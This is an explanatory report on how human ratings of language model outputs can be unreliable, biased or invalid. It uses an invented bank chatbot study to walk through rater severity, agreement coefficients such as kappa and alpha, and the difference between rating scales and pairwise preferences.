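# Reliability, Bias and Generalisation in Human Evaluation of Language Model Outputs

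## What is a human evaluation of generated text, and what can go wrong with it?

A human evaluation of generated text is a study in which people read text written by a computer program and judge how good it is. The practice grew up in natural language generation, the branch of computing that builds programs to put information into words, such as weather reports from forecast data, summaries of news articles, translations and replies in a conversation. Older automatic measures mostly compare the program's text with one that a person wrote. But a request usually has many good answers, and a human reader can accept one that doesn't resemble the text used for comparison. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, called human evaluation the gold standard for almost every task of this kind.

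Human judgments are measurements, and they can fail in the ways other measurements do. The easiest way to see how is to use an invented study small enough to check by hand.

### One small evaluation

A bank wants to know which of two chatbots, A and B, answers customers' questions about money more accurately. Each chatbot is a system, the program whose output people will judge. The bank's staff write ten questions, or prompts, and put each one to both systems, which gives them twenty answers. They hire three raters, Nadia, Piet and Ruth, to judge the answers. An item is whatever a rater judges in one go, which here is a single answer shown with its question. The criterion, the quality the staff want the raters to judge, is factual accuracy, scored from 1 (mostly wrong) to 5 (no errors). Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) note in *Natural Language Generation* that five-point scales are common.

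In direct rating, a rater scores one text on a scale. The bank could instead have asked for relative judgments, by showing raters both answers to a question and asking which is more accurate. The most common kind of relative judgment is a preference between two texts. According to Celikyilmaz and colleagues, direct ratings can be inconsistent and hard to compare. They say that raters sometimes agree more when they compare texts, but that comparisons don't measure absolute quality, so a rater may prefer one of two answers when both are terrible. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as systems are added. Comparing every pair takes one comparison per prompt for two systems and 105 for fifteen. Belz and Kow compared rating scales with preferences in 2010, and continuous with discrete rating scales in 2011.

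The staff average the ratings for each system and judge the one with the higher average to be better. That average is a system-level result, while a single rating is an item-level result. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in machine translations. They then compared how pairs of raters ranked the systems, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For English-Chinese, the average correlation was 0.29 on single documents and 0.85 on all the documents that both raters had seen, taken together. So two people can disagree a good deal about individual texts and still agree on which system is better.

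The bank's study is small, but real ones are usually not large either. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a survey in which the median evaluation covered 100 texts and 39% of papers used between one and five raters.

### What a rating contains

Suppose Ruth gives A's answer about mortgages a 3. Statisticians would treat that 3 as a sum:

rating = overall average + system effect + item effect − rater severity + interactions + residual noise

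The system effect is how far A's answers are above or below the average for all the systems, and it is the only part the bank cares about. The item effect here comes from the question. Mortgages are hard, so both chatbots tend to lose marks on them. Severity is Ruth's habit of marking lower than other people whatever she reads. Interactions are effects that depend on a particular combination. For example, A may be strong on mortgages and weak on pensions, or Ruth may be strict only about tax because she used to work in a tax office. Residual noise is whatever remains, such as a lapse of attention or an arbitrary choice between 3 and 4.

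Two common checks on raters measure different mixtures of these parts. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different raters' judgments of the same items match, so both severity and noise can lower it. Self-consistency is how closely one rater's judgments match when that rater judges the same items again. Severity does not lower self-consistency, since Ruth is harsh both times, but noise does. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, warn that a single person's scores are not always consistent.

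In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people each rated ten chatbots' answers to the same 62 questions, for a total of 29,140 ratings. The choice of chatbot accounted for 41% of the variation in scores, the question for 14% and the rater's general tendency for 9%. The other 36% was residual, which the researchers call observation noise. That label overstates the raters' inconsistency, because the statistical model had no separate terms for interactions and the residual therefore includes them. The percentages also apply to an unusual criterion, closeness to one expert-approved answer, on which a good answer that took a different approach could score badly.

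Every rater in that study saw every answer, so a harsh rater lowered the scores of all ten chatbots together, and the 9% could not favour any of them. *Generalizability theory*, the branch of measurement that estimates these parts, distinguishes relative error from absolute error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the distinction in a tutorial on ratings by language models. Relative error includes only the parts that change how the rated items rank. Absolute error also includes the parts that shift all scores up or down, so it matters when judging whether a system meets a fixed threshold.

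Psychometricians, who study measurement in educational and psychological tests, often write the sum in another form, because a five-point scale has ends and its steps may be unequal. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) models the logarithm of the odds that an output gets a given score rather than the one just below it. Those log-odds equal the output's quality, minus the difficulty of the criterion, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for that step of the scale. Each rater has their own thresholds, so the model can capture centrality, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale, as well as severity.

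### How a harsh rater reverses a ranking

Suppose the bank's staff carelessly put the twenty answers in a queue and let the raters take what they like. Ruth works fastest and takes ten, eight of which happen to be A's. Nadia and Piet take five each. All three think A is better, by half a point on average, but Ruth marks one point lower than the other two.

| Rater | Answers by A | Average for A | Answers by B | Average for B |
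|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1 | 4.0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Piet | 1 | 4.0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Ruth | 8 | 3.0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| All ratings | 10 | **3.2** | 10 | **3.3** |

B gets the higher average score, although no rater prefers it. Ruth scores answers one point lower than the other raters do, and she rated 80% of A's answers and 20% of B's. This lowered A's average by 0.6 points relative to B's, more than A's real lead of 0.5. If all three people had rated all twenty answers, A would have won by about 3.7 to 3.2.

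An obvious correction is to subtract each rater's average from their scores. Ruth's average is 2.9 and the others' is 3.6, and after the subtraction A leads again, but by 0.32 instead of 0.5. The lead is smaller because Ruth's average came mostly from A's answers, so subtracting it removed some of A's real quality along with her harshness. If Ruth had seen only A's answers and the others only B's, the subtraction would have erased the difference between A and B. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) makes the general point about the yearly machine translation contest that when two raters score different texts, nobody can tell from the averages alone whether one rater is lenient or had better texts.

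Planning from the start which rater scores which translations works better. Riley and colleagues simulated many evaluations by repeatedly sampling from their translators' ratings, and measured how often a second run upheld every significant difference found in the first. For English-German, giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled that rate compared with assigning them without any rule.

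The same thing may have happened in a real and influential dataset. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed scores that 15 raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models that OpenAI had trained in different ways. On the raw averages, one conventionally trained model scored higher than all the other models. After adjustment for severity and centrality, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above even the human-written summaries. One of the two had been scored by a rater who was harsh and kept to the middle of the scale. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the researchers fitted their statistical model to each source separately, which leaves some doubt about whether the adjusted scores share a common scale. They call the work a proof of concept.

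### Four ways to fail

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the classical account of reliability to generated text. In this account, an observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If the variance of the systems' average scores is 0.10 and error contributes 0.04 of it, reliability is 0.6. In an unreliable evaluation, random error obscures the real differences between systems. Collecting more ratings helps because random errors tend to cancel.

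Bias is a systematic shift in judgments caused by something other than the criterion, and collecting more ratings does not remove it. If the bank collects another thousand ratings with the same uneven division of work, B will still win, and the result will look more certain. A rater's severity does not always cause bias, because the effect of a rater's quirks depends on how the study assigns items. If Ruth had been given her eight answers from A by chance, a second run might give her eight from B, and her harshness would show up as unreliability instead.

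Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. If the bank gives its raters no reference material, they might score accuracy by how confident an answer sounds. They could then agree perfectly with each other, and with their own scores a month later, while measuring confidence instead of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues count systematic error as a failure of validity, so bias and invalidity overlap, but they are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. A statistician can estimate Ruth's severity and correct for it, but no adjustment will turn ratings of confidence into ratings of accuracy. Vague criteria make this failure more likely, and they are common. Gehrmann and colleagues report a survey of 165 papers in which researchers used the word "fluency" for 15 different qualities.

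An evaluation can be reliable, unbiased and valid for the cases it covers, and still mislead anyone who applies it more widely. Generalisation is how far a result holds for raters, items, settings or systems that were not in the study. The danger is that the comparison between systems may change with the raters, items or settings. In the 47-rater study, Google's Gemini deviated less from the expert answers than any other chatbot on reasoning questions, at 26%, but its deviation on questions of professional knowledge was 83%, about as bad as the weakest chatbot's. Anthropic's Claude stayed between 40% and 55% in all six subject areas. Which of the two looks better depends on the questions, and repeating the study with the same questions would give the same result without revealing this.

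Statisticians deal with this by treating a study's questions and raters as samples. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, a 2025 study of essay scoring, treats its tasks and raters as samples from larger sets of possible tasks and raters. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates a model's performance on the questions in a standard AI test from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Performance on the wider population is more uncertain, so a clear difference between two models on the test may not be clear across that population. Raters also need to be treated as a sample, because their differences are not always mistakes. Knowles and Lo give the example of a translation that is ideal in one dialect and wrong in another.

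### From one-line descriptions to long answers

The texts that raters judge have become longer, and their typical faults have changed. A sample item in Celikyilmaz and colleagues is the sentence "Blue Spice is a coffee shop in the city centre", which a rater can check in seconds against the three facts it came from. Early systems mostly produced texts of about that length or slightly longer, such as short weather reports, whereas current ones can write thousands of words. Van Miltenburg and Lin observe that the older rule-based programs tended to be correct but not always fluent, while neural systems tend to be fluent but not always correct. Any reader can spot a clumsy sentence, but a rater may have to look up a claim to find out that it is false. This is slow. In one careful protocol that Gehrmann and colleagues describe, a rater needed 20 to 30 minutes for a 300-word text, at a cost of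 about $30. At that rate, the usual hundred texts would take one rater 33 to 50 hours and cost $3,000. Most studies cannot afford this for long chatbot answers, so a rater may rely on a quick reading.

### What the verdicts are for

Human evaluations have three main uses, and errors have different consequences in each. The oldest use is to rank systems. Researchers use rankings to decide which ideas to pursue, and companies use them to decide which products to launch, so a bank that relies on careless ratings could buy the worse chatbot.

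Developers also use human verdicts to train models. In the project that produced the summaries Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed, OpenAI's researchers collected preferences between pairs of summaries, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and trained the summariser to score well with that model. If the raters favoured something other than quality, the summariser could learn to supply it, even in texts that no rater sees.

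The third use is checking automatic judges, which are language models that rate or compare outputs in place of people. They have spread fast. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found automatic judges in 46% of the text generation papers they analysed from 2025 and human evaluation in 43%, but only 16% of that year's papers checked the judge against people. Unreliable human ratings limit what such checks can show. A correlation between two sets of scores cannot, on average, exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so if the human scores have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect judge will reach only about 0.71. The choice of human raters also affects the result. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared seven automatic judges with human ratings of 1,600 summaries. The judges'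 estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the ratings of a panel of three experts and five crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks online), and 0.69 with those of the three experts alone.

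## How is agreement between raters measured, and what does a low figure mean?

Researchers who check their raters usually do so by measuring inter-rater agreement. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, read 135 papers with human evaluations from natural language generation conferences and found that only 18% reported an agreement figure. Most of those figures were low by the usual standards. A low figure may mean that the raters were careless, but it can also result from how the coefficient is calculated or from reasonable disagreement about a text.

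### The main coefficients

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but raters who don't read the items will still agree on some by chance (about half, if both choose between two labels by coin toss). Several other measures correct for chance agreement.

| Coefficient | Formula | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | P(A) | Any labels, as a first look |
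| Cohen's kappa | (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)) | Unordered labels from two raters |
| Fleiss's kappa | The same, with P(E) from all raters' labels pooled | Unordered labels from several raters, with equally many ratings per item |
| Gwet's AC1 | The same, with another estimate of P(E) | Unordered labels, one of them much commoner than the rest |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − D(O) / D(E) | Labels, ranks or scores, even with ratings missing |
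| Kendall's W | 12S / (m²(n³ − n)) | Complete rankings |
| Intraclass correlation | V(items) / (V(items) + V(error)) | Numerical scores |

In the kappa formula, P(A) is the observed agreement and P(E) is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's version calculates P(E) from how often each rater uses each label. If Nadia calls 20% of the bank's chatbot answers wrong and Piet calls 30% wrong, by chance they would both say "wrong" on 6% of the answers and both say "right" on 56%, so P(E) is 0.62. Kappa is 1 when raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Cohen's and Fleiss's versions both treat a 4 against a 5 as the same size of disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so they are poorly suited to rating scales, though a weighted form of Cohen's counts near misses as partial agreement.

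Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D(O)/D(E), where D(O) is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and D(E) is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole study. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. With squared differences, ratings of 4 and 5 have a distance of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 have a distance of 16.

Kendall's W, which Belz and Kow used in their work on rating scales, measures agreement among raters who each rank the same texts. Each text's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is S divided by its largest possible value. If three raters rank four texts 1-2-3-4, 1-2-4-3 and 2-1-3-4, the totals are 4, 5, 10 and 11. S is then 37 out of a possible 45, so W is 0.82.

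The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items. One version counts differences in raters' severity as error. The bank would need this version if it had Ruth, a harsh rater, score most of chatbot A's answers. Another version leaves those differences out, which is fine for comparing systems when every rater scores every answer.

Researchers often choose an unsuitable measure. Of the 24 papers in the survey that reported agreement, nine used a coefficient that did not suit their data, and three reported a "kappa" without specifying which one.

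### When errors are rare

Suppose Nadia and Piet each mark the same 100 answers as "error" or "no error". They agree that 90 have no error. Of the remaining ten, Nadia flags five and Piet flags the other five. The table compares this case with a set of answers in which errors are much more common.

| | Rare errors | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "no error" | 90 | 45 |
| Both say "error" | 0 | 45 |
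| Only Nadia says "error" | 5 | 5 |
| Only Piet says "error" | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the set where errors are rare, each rater says "no error" 95% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Nadia and Piet reached slightly less, 0.90, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. In the balanced set, each rater uses each label half the time, so P(E) is 0.5 and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are almost the same as Cohen's kappa in both sets.

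AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet reasoned that raters guess only on items they find hard, and that there can't be many hard items when nearly all the labels are the same. For two labels, P(E) becomes 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the raters flag. Here q is 0.05, so P(E) is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.900 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89.

For the bank, the low kappa is a better guide than AC1, a popular alternative for avoiding what statisticians call the kappa paradox. Nadia and Piet did not agree on a single error. Either most of their ten flags are false alarms, or the answers contain many errors and each rater misses most of them. AC1 does not reveal this problem. If Piet stopped reading and marked everything "no error", kappa would be 0, but AC1 would rise to 0.95. Reporting agreement separately for each label shows the problem clearly,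 since the other rater matched 180 of the 190 "no error" marks but none of the ten "error" marks.

Verbal labels for these coefficients mislead, since the same 90% agreement can yield −0.05 or 0.80. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, values above 0.6 and up to 0.8 are "substantial". In 1980, Krippendorff proposed discarding anything below 0.67. The average alpha in the survey by Amidei and colleagues was 0.62, which is "substantial" on the first scale but low enough to discard on the second.

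Coarser labels also raise kappa. *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2018) cites a study in which people assigned dictionary senses to nouns. Merging similar senses cut the number per noun from 7.6 to 4 and raised the average kappa from 0.46 to 0.86. This moved agreement from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, although the raters had not become any better at distinguishing senses.

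Some indexes of agreement don't correct for chance. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two people score each of 8,617 texts from 1 to 5. The paper reported "high" agreement of 0.84 on an index that compares the raters' differences with the largest differences possible. The average score was 4.33. Two people who ignored the texts and tossed coins to choose between 4 and 5 would get more than 0.9 on this kind of index, but about 0 on kappa or alpha. The 0.84 is therefore not evidence that the raters were careful, though they may well have been.

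### Reliable averages from unreliable raters

People who rank systems care about averages, and an average can be reliable when the single judgments behind it are not. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from r, the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose 30% of the variance in one rater's scores comes from real differences between the texts and 70% is error, so that r is 0.30. Averaging the scores of five raters keeps the real variance at 30 but divides the error variance by five, to 14. The reliability of the average is therefore 30/(30 + 14), or 0.68. With ten raters it is 30/(30 + 7), or 0.81, and reaching 0.90 would take 21 raters.

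The formula assumes raters err independently, so it counts an error they all share, such as mistaking a confident tone for accuracy, as a real difference between the texts.

Averaging over many texts also raises agreement, as with the translators who agreed far better on whole sets of documents than on single ones. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026), three raters marked the errors in 240 texts that four systems had written from data such as weather readings and phone specifications. Alpha was 0.37 for the marks compared word by word, 0.58 for the number of errors in each text and 0.90 for each system's average number of errors.

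Some of the word-by-word disagreement was trivial. For example, one rater might mark "5000 mAh" as the error and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". Comparing only the number of errors hides these small differences, but it also hides larger ones, because two raters who each find one error in a text agree on the count even if they marked different sentences.

The 0.90 may also be high partly because two of the four systems were far better than the others. On a combined error score from 0 to 1, they got 0.09 and 0.15, while the others got 0.77 and 0.91. Raters could easily agree about averages that far apart and still be unable to tell the two good systems from each other. All three raters were also researchers on the project, so they may have shared ideas about errors that outsiders would not have.

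Averaging did not improve agreement on misleading statements, which are not strictly false but invite a wrong conclusion. Alpha was 0.02 for words, 0.03 for texts and −0.07 for systems. Rarity, which can lower alpha as it did for Nadia and Piet, is probably not the main reason. An automatic judge found misleading statements in 32 of the 240 texts and miscellaneous faults, such as bad grammar or repetition, in 40, yet the raters reached an alpha of 0.71 per text on the miscellaneous faults. The raters seem to have had almost no shared idea of what counts as misleading, and if r is 0 in the Spearman-Brown formula, the result is 0 however many raters take part.

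### Is low agreement a fault?

Researchers often train raters to standardise their judgments, as Celikyilmaz and colleagues note, and have traditionally treated any remaining disagreement as error. There is good evidence that some disagreement is error. In an experiment by Godwin and Piwek, three raters discussed the five criteria over three rounds, and their agreement on one criterion reached 0.94. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which detailed instructions raised agreement about machine translations.

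Amidei and colleagues came to doubt the traditional answer after trying to write better guidelines. Their raters judged mostly human-written questions about a paragraph, using criteria such as fluency and whether the paragraph contained the answer. The team revised the guidelines over three rounds of trials, then gave ten questions to seven raters, including two of the researchers. Agreement was still below 0.67 on every criterion, and the lowest figure was 0.11.

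When the raters discussed their answers, many of the differences had understandable causes. Some British raters found "in what city" awkward and wanted "which". A scrambled question about how many incarnations a Time Lord can have made sense only to people who knew the television series *Doctor Who*. One rater would not assume that a book's place of printing was also its place of publication. The 2018 paper concludes that such differences are part of language, and that pushing agreement as high as possible may reward simple, unnatural text.

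This argument seems right about taste but weaker about other sources of disagreement. Some raters failed to notice that a question asked about the "Palace of Four Windows" when the paragraph said "Winds". That is a plain mistake, yet the paper lists it as a source of disagreement that guidelines cannot remove. The researchers could have settled the *Doctor Who* case by deciding who the questions were for. The paper also relies on a study of grammar labelling in which two experts with a 449-page manual still disagreed. But that study found that the experts' difficulty in following the rules mattered more than gaps in the rules, which sounds more like error than legitimate variety.

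Their 2019 paper makes a more practical proposal, to report a correlation called gamma alongside the agreement coefficient. Among the pairs of texts to which each rater gave two different scores, gamma is the share that the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Three experts scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4, and their scores had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.52 and a gamma of 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second was consistently more generous than the first, and the third more generous than the second. These scores would fail Krippendorff's cut-off, although the experts put the descriptions in almost the same order.

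Gamma tends to run high because it ignores ties, which are common on a four-point scale. Correlation also doesn't detect consistent differences in severity. If Ruth always scored one point below Nadia, their percent agreement would be 0 and their correlation 1, so the bank could not have detected the difference from a correlation. Reporting both percent agreement and correlation is sensible because each misses something.

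Other researchers go further and treat disagreement as information worth keeping. Researchers usually average the labels or take the majority label, which makes a rater far from the average look biased. Fleisig and colleagues point out that this rater may know the most, for instance as a member of the group that a remark insults. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, likewise hold that the acceptable amount of variation depends on the task. Much of the evidence that Fleisig and colleagues cite comes from labelling hate speech, where a rater's background obviously matters. It is less clear how much of this evidence applies to judging the accuracy of an answer about mortgages, though they give examples of disagreement in tasks that look clear-cut, such as labelling pictures.

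Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items to which a single rater could reasonably give more than one rating. The cause may be ambiguity, where the rater lacks some context, or vagueness, where the criterion is incompletely defined. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", the rater has to pick one, and the answer doesn't record that the other was also acceptable.

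Suppose raters split evenly on whether an answer is helpful. Half may be sure that it is and half sure that it isn't, or all of them may find both "yes" and "no" defensible and pick at random. The ratings and any coefficient computed from them are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove, for their model of how raters choose, that forced choices cannot distinguish these cases unless the instructions tell undecided raters what to do, for instance by offering a "maybe".

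They also tested how this affects the choice of an automatic judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine language models. The judge that best matched forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using the full sets of acceptable ratings. However, they had no such sets from human raters, so they simulated them under a range of assumptions. The 31% figure therefore suggests how large the loss could be but is little evidence of its usual size.

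### Telling mistakes from real differences

An agreement coefficient alone can't show which of these accounts fits a given study. The most useful additional evidence is self-consistency. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes giving raters some of the same items again later, to separate the reasons for disagreement. If Nadia and Piet each give the same answers a month later, their disagreement is stable and may come from taste, knowledge, severity or a different reading of the criterion. If Piet contradicts himself, at least some of his disagreement with Nadia does not come from a difference of view. The paper's review of the language-processing literature found that very few publications report self-consistency. In its own experiments on four tasks, raters changed some of their answers.

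A rater who changes an answer may be careless, or may find two ratings defensible and pick a different one each time. Researchers can check by letting raters tick every rating they would accept. They can also include control items, which are so clear-cut that no reasonable person should disagree about them. A rater who gets several of these wrong is probably not paying attention. Even stable answers are limited evidence, since a rater may misunderstand the criterion in the same way every time.

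Discussion between raters can also help distinguish oversights from preferences. A rater who overlooked the word "Windows" will probably change their verdict once someone points it out, while one who prefers "which city" probably won't. But raters may also defer to whoever sounds most certain, and Amidei and colleagues warn that another group might reach a different consensus. A researcher could test for this by having two groups discuss the same items separately and comparing their verdicts.

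If agreement rises when the researchers define a criterion more clearly, the raters had probably been interpreting it differently. But wording can also change the judgment itself. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the same material either as a matter of fact or as a possible breach of a rule. For example, they judged whether an outfit fitted a description, or whether it broke a dress code with the same description. People were less willing to say that something broke the rule than to say that it had the features the rule describes. Two groups of raters could therefore each agree well among themselves and still reach different verdicts because their instructions differed.

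### Why high agreement does not prove validity

Agreement coefficients measure only how closely raters match each other, so they rise just as much when raters make the same mistake as when they are all correct. Researchers can also raise agreement by replacing the criterion with something easier to see. If the bank told its raters to judge accuracy by counting each answer's sources, they would agree almost perfectly, and a chatbot that invents sources could get the highest ratings. To find out whether the ratings measure accuracy, the bank would do better to plant known errors in some of the answers and see how many the raters catch.

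## Does the way the question is asked change the answer?

The bank's raters scored the accuracy of each chatbot answer from 1 to 5. The staff could instead have given them a slider without numbers, shown them two answers side by side, or asked about "quality". Some of these choices hardly affect which system ranks first, while others change what the raters are judging.

### Boxes or a slider

Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, used six experiments to test whether a slider could replace the tick-boxes that almost everyone in language processing then used. Their tick-box scale had seven boxes with verbal labels, the best being "perfectly fluent" or "perfectly clear". Their slider was an unmarked line with a pointer that started in the middle, and the software turned its final position into a number from 0 to 100.

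Half the experiments used wind forecasts such as "SSE 28-32 INCREASING 36-40 BY MID AFTERNOON". Ten systems and human forecasters had written one for each of 22 dates. In each of these experiments, 22 university staff rated 22 forecasts each, which took about 15 minutes. The other half used short descriptions that pick out one picture from a set, such as "the small blue fan". Six systems and two groups of people had described 112 picture sets, and eight linguistics students rated 112 descriptions each in about an hour. Raters gave every text one score for how well it read and one for how clear it was. For the forecasts, one group used the boxes on two occasions and another used the slider once. For the pictures, one group used the slider twice and another used the boxes once.

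Belz and Kow assigned the texts by a repeated Latin square, which prevents the problem that harsh Ruth caused in the bank's study. With three chatbots and three questions, one square would look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
| Piet | Chatbot B | Chatbot C | Chatbot A |
| Ruth | Chatbot C | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |

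Each rater sees every chatbot once and every question once, so Ruth's severity lowers all three averages equally. Larger studies repeat such squares. With fourteen eight-by-eight squares, every rater of the picture descriptions judged 14 texts from each source. But each description went to only one rater per experiment, so nobody could check whether two raters agreed about it.

The table gives the main results. Where a cell has two figures, the boxes come first and the slider second.

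| | Pictures: clarity | Pictures: fluency | Forecasts: clarity | Forecasts: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between system averages from the two scales | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Kendall's W | 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.48 |
| Correlation between the same raters' two sets of scores | 0.67 (slider) | 0.59 (slider) | 0.66 (boxes) | 0.70 (boxes) |
| F-ratio for system | 8.8 / 6.4 | 13.3 / 17.2 | 23.5 / 23.5 | 24.4 / 22.5 |
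| F-ratio for rater | 12.6 / 13.1 | 27.4 / 17.5 | 4.8 / 6.9 | 4.8 / 5.6 |
| Significant differences between systems | 8 / 7 of 28 | 14 / 15 of 28 | 24 / 25 of 55 | 23 / 26 of 55 |

The system averages barely depended on the scale. When the picture raters used the slider a second time, their new averages correlated with their old ones at 0.87 for clarity and 0.94 for fluency. Switching both the scale and the raters therefore changed the averages no more than asking the same people again. The ranking of the systems was less stable, with a rank correlation between the scales of only 0.71 for the fluency of forecasts, probably because systems with similar scores swapped places.

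Individual judgments were much less stable. Retest correlations of 0.59 to 0.70 mean that 30 to 40% of the variation in single scores did not carry over from one occasion to the next. Belz and Kow called the boxes marginally more stable, but they repeated the boxes only on forecasts and the slider only on pictures, so the difference could come from the texts. Kendall's W ranged from 0.45 to 0.73 across the six experiments. No two raters scored the same picture description, so W here must reflect how similarly they ordered the systems, which is easier to agree on than single texts.

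An F-ratio compares the variation between groups of scores with the variation inside them. Researchers want a high ratio when they group scores by system and a low one when they group them by rater. In the picture data, the ratio for raters was higher than the ratio for systems in all four analyses, so the scores depended more on the rater than on the system that wrote the text. The Latin square prevented differences between raters from favouring any system, which could have happened in the bank's study.

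Belz and Kow could also test validity, which few studies manage. In a separate experiment, people had used each description to try to find the right picture. Their success with a source's descriptions correlated with its average clarity score at between 0.87 and 0.93, but with its fluency score at only 0.3 to 0.5. The clarity scores therefore reflected how well the descriptions helped readers find the picture, while readers could still choose the wrong picture from a fluent description.

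They concluded that sliders are at least as good as boxes and should be used more widely, partly because their raters strongly preferred sliders, though they gave no figures for that preference. The experiments support using either scale to compare systems' averages in a balanced study, but are weaker evidence that the scales are equivalent in general. The 0.96 correlation was calculated from only eight averages, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.99. Raters can also take in a phrase like "the small blue fan" at a glance, so these experiments could not show how well either scale works when someone scoring two pages of mortgage advice must decide which strengths and faults count.

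The raters' preference for sliders influenced practice within months. *The First Surface Realisation Shared Task* (Belz, White and colleagues, 2011) cites it as the reason for using sliders in a contest between programs that turn grammatical descriptions into sentences. Linguistics students rated clarity, readability and closeness in meaning to the original newspaper sentence. Five students rated 100 sentences each in the first track, and six rated 50 each in the second. As a check, some items paired the original sentence with itself, which should have scored 100 for closeness in meaning. These items averaged 96.7 in the first track. The organisers remarked that raters could not easily see whether the pointer stood at 98 or 100, so a difference of a point or two on such a slider is not always meaningful.

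### One text at a time, or two together

Asking raters to compare texts changes the task more than replacing boxes with a slider does. In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), Belz and Kow ran three pairs of experiments in which one group of raters scored single texts and another saw two texts together. The second group moved a pointer towards the text they preferred, and further if the preference was strong. Two of the pairs used the wind forecasts and the picture descriptions. The third used openings of Wikipedia biographies in which systems had chosen how to refer to people, for example by full name or by pronoun.

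In the table, the figures for direct ratings come before the arrow and those for relative judgments after it.

| Texts and criterion | Trials | Significant differences | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, clarity | 300 → 300 | 19 → 26 of 45 | 0.54 → 0.72 |
| Biographies, fluency | 300 → 300 | 27 → 24 of 45 | 0.76 → 0.73 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 484 → 1,210 | 24 → 34 of 55 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
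| Forecasts, fluency | 484 → 1,210 | 23 → 32 of 55 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Pictures, clarity | 896 → 3,136 | 7 → 19 of 28 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Pictures, fluency | 896 → 3,136 | 15 → 22 of 28 | 0.68 → 0.65 |

Relative judgments did better on most measures, but some of the gain comes from having more trials. More data make smaller differences statistically significant. They also make each rater's averages more stable, which raises W. In the forecast experiments, a rater's average for a system came from two judgments with direct rating and about ten with comparison, yet W for fluency rose by only 0.01.

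The biographies are the fairest test, because the number of trials was the same. Comparison helped a good deal with clarity but did slightly worse on fluency. Self-consistency, which Belz and Kow could measure only for this pair, followed the same pattern, rising from 0.53 to 0.69 for clarity and falling from 0.72 to 0.71 for fluency. They suspected that raters find clarity hard to score on its own, which seems plausible, since a reader who sees only one version of a biography may not realise how much clearer it could have been. They suggested that fluency didn't improve partly because raters compared each system's text only with the Wikipedia original and never with another system's.

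The 2010 paper also attributed the large differences in raters' severity on the picture descriptions to the slider, since an unnumbered line gives people few reference points. The 2011 results count against this explanation. When other students scored the same descriptions using seven labelled boxes, the F-ratio for the rater effect was about the same as with the slider for clarity and much higher for fluency.

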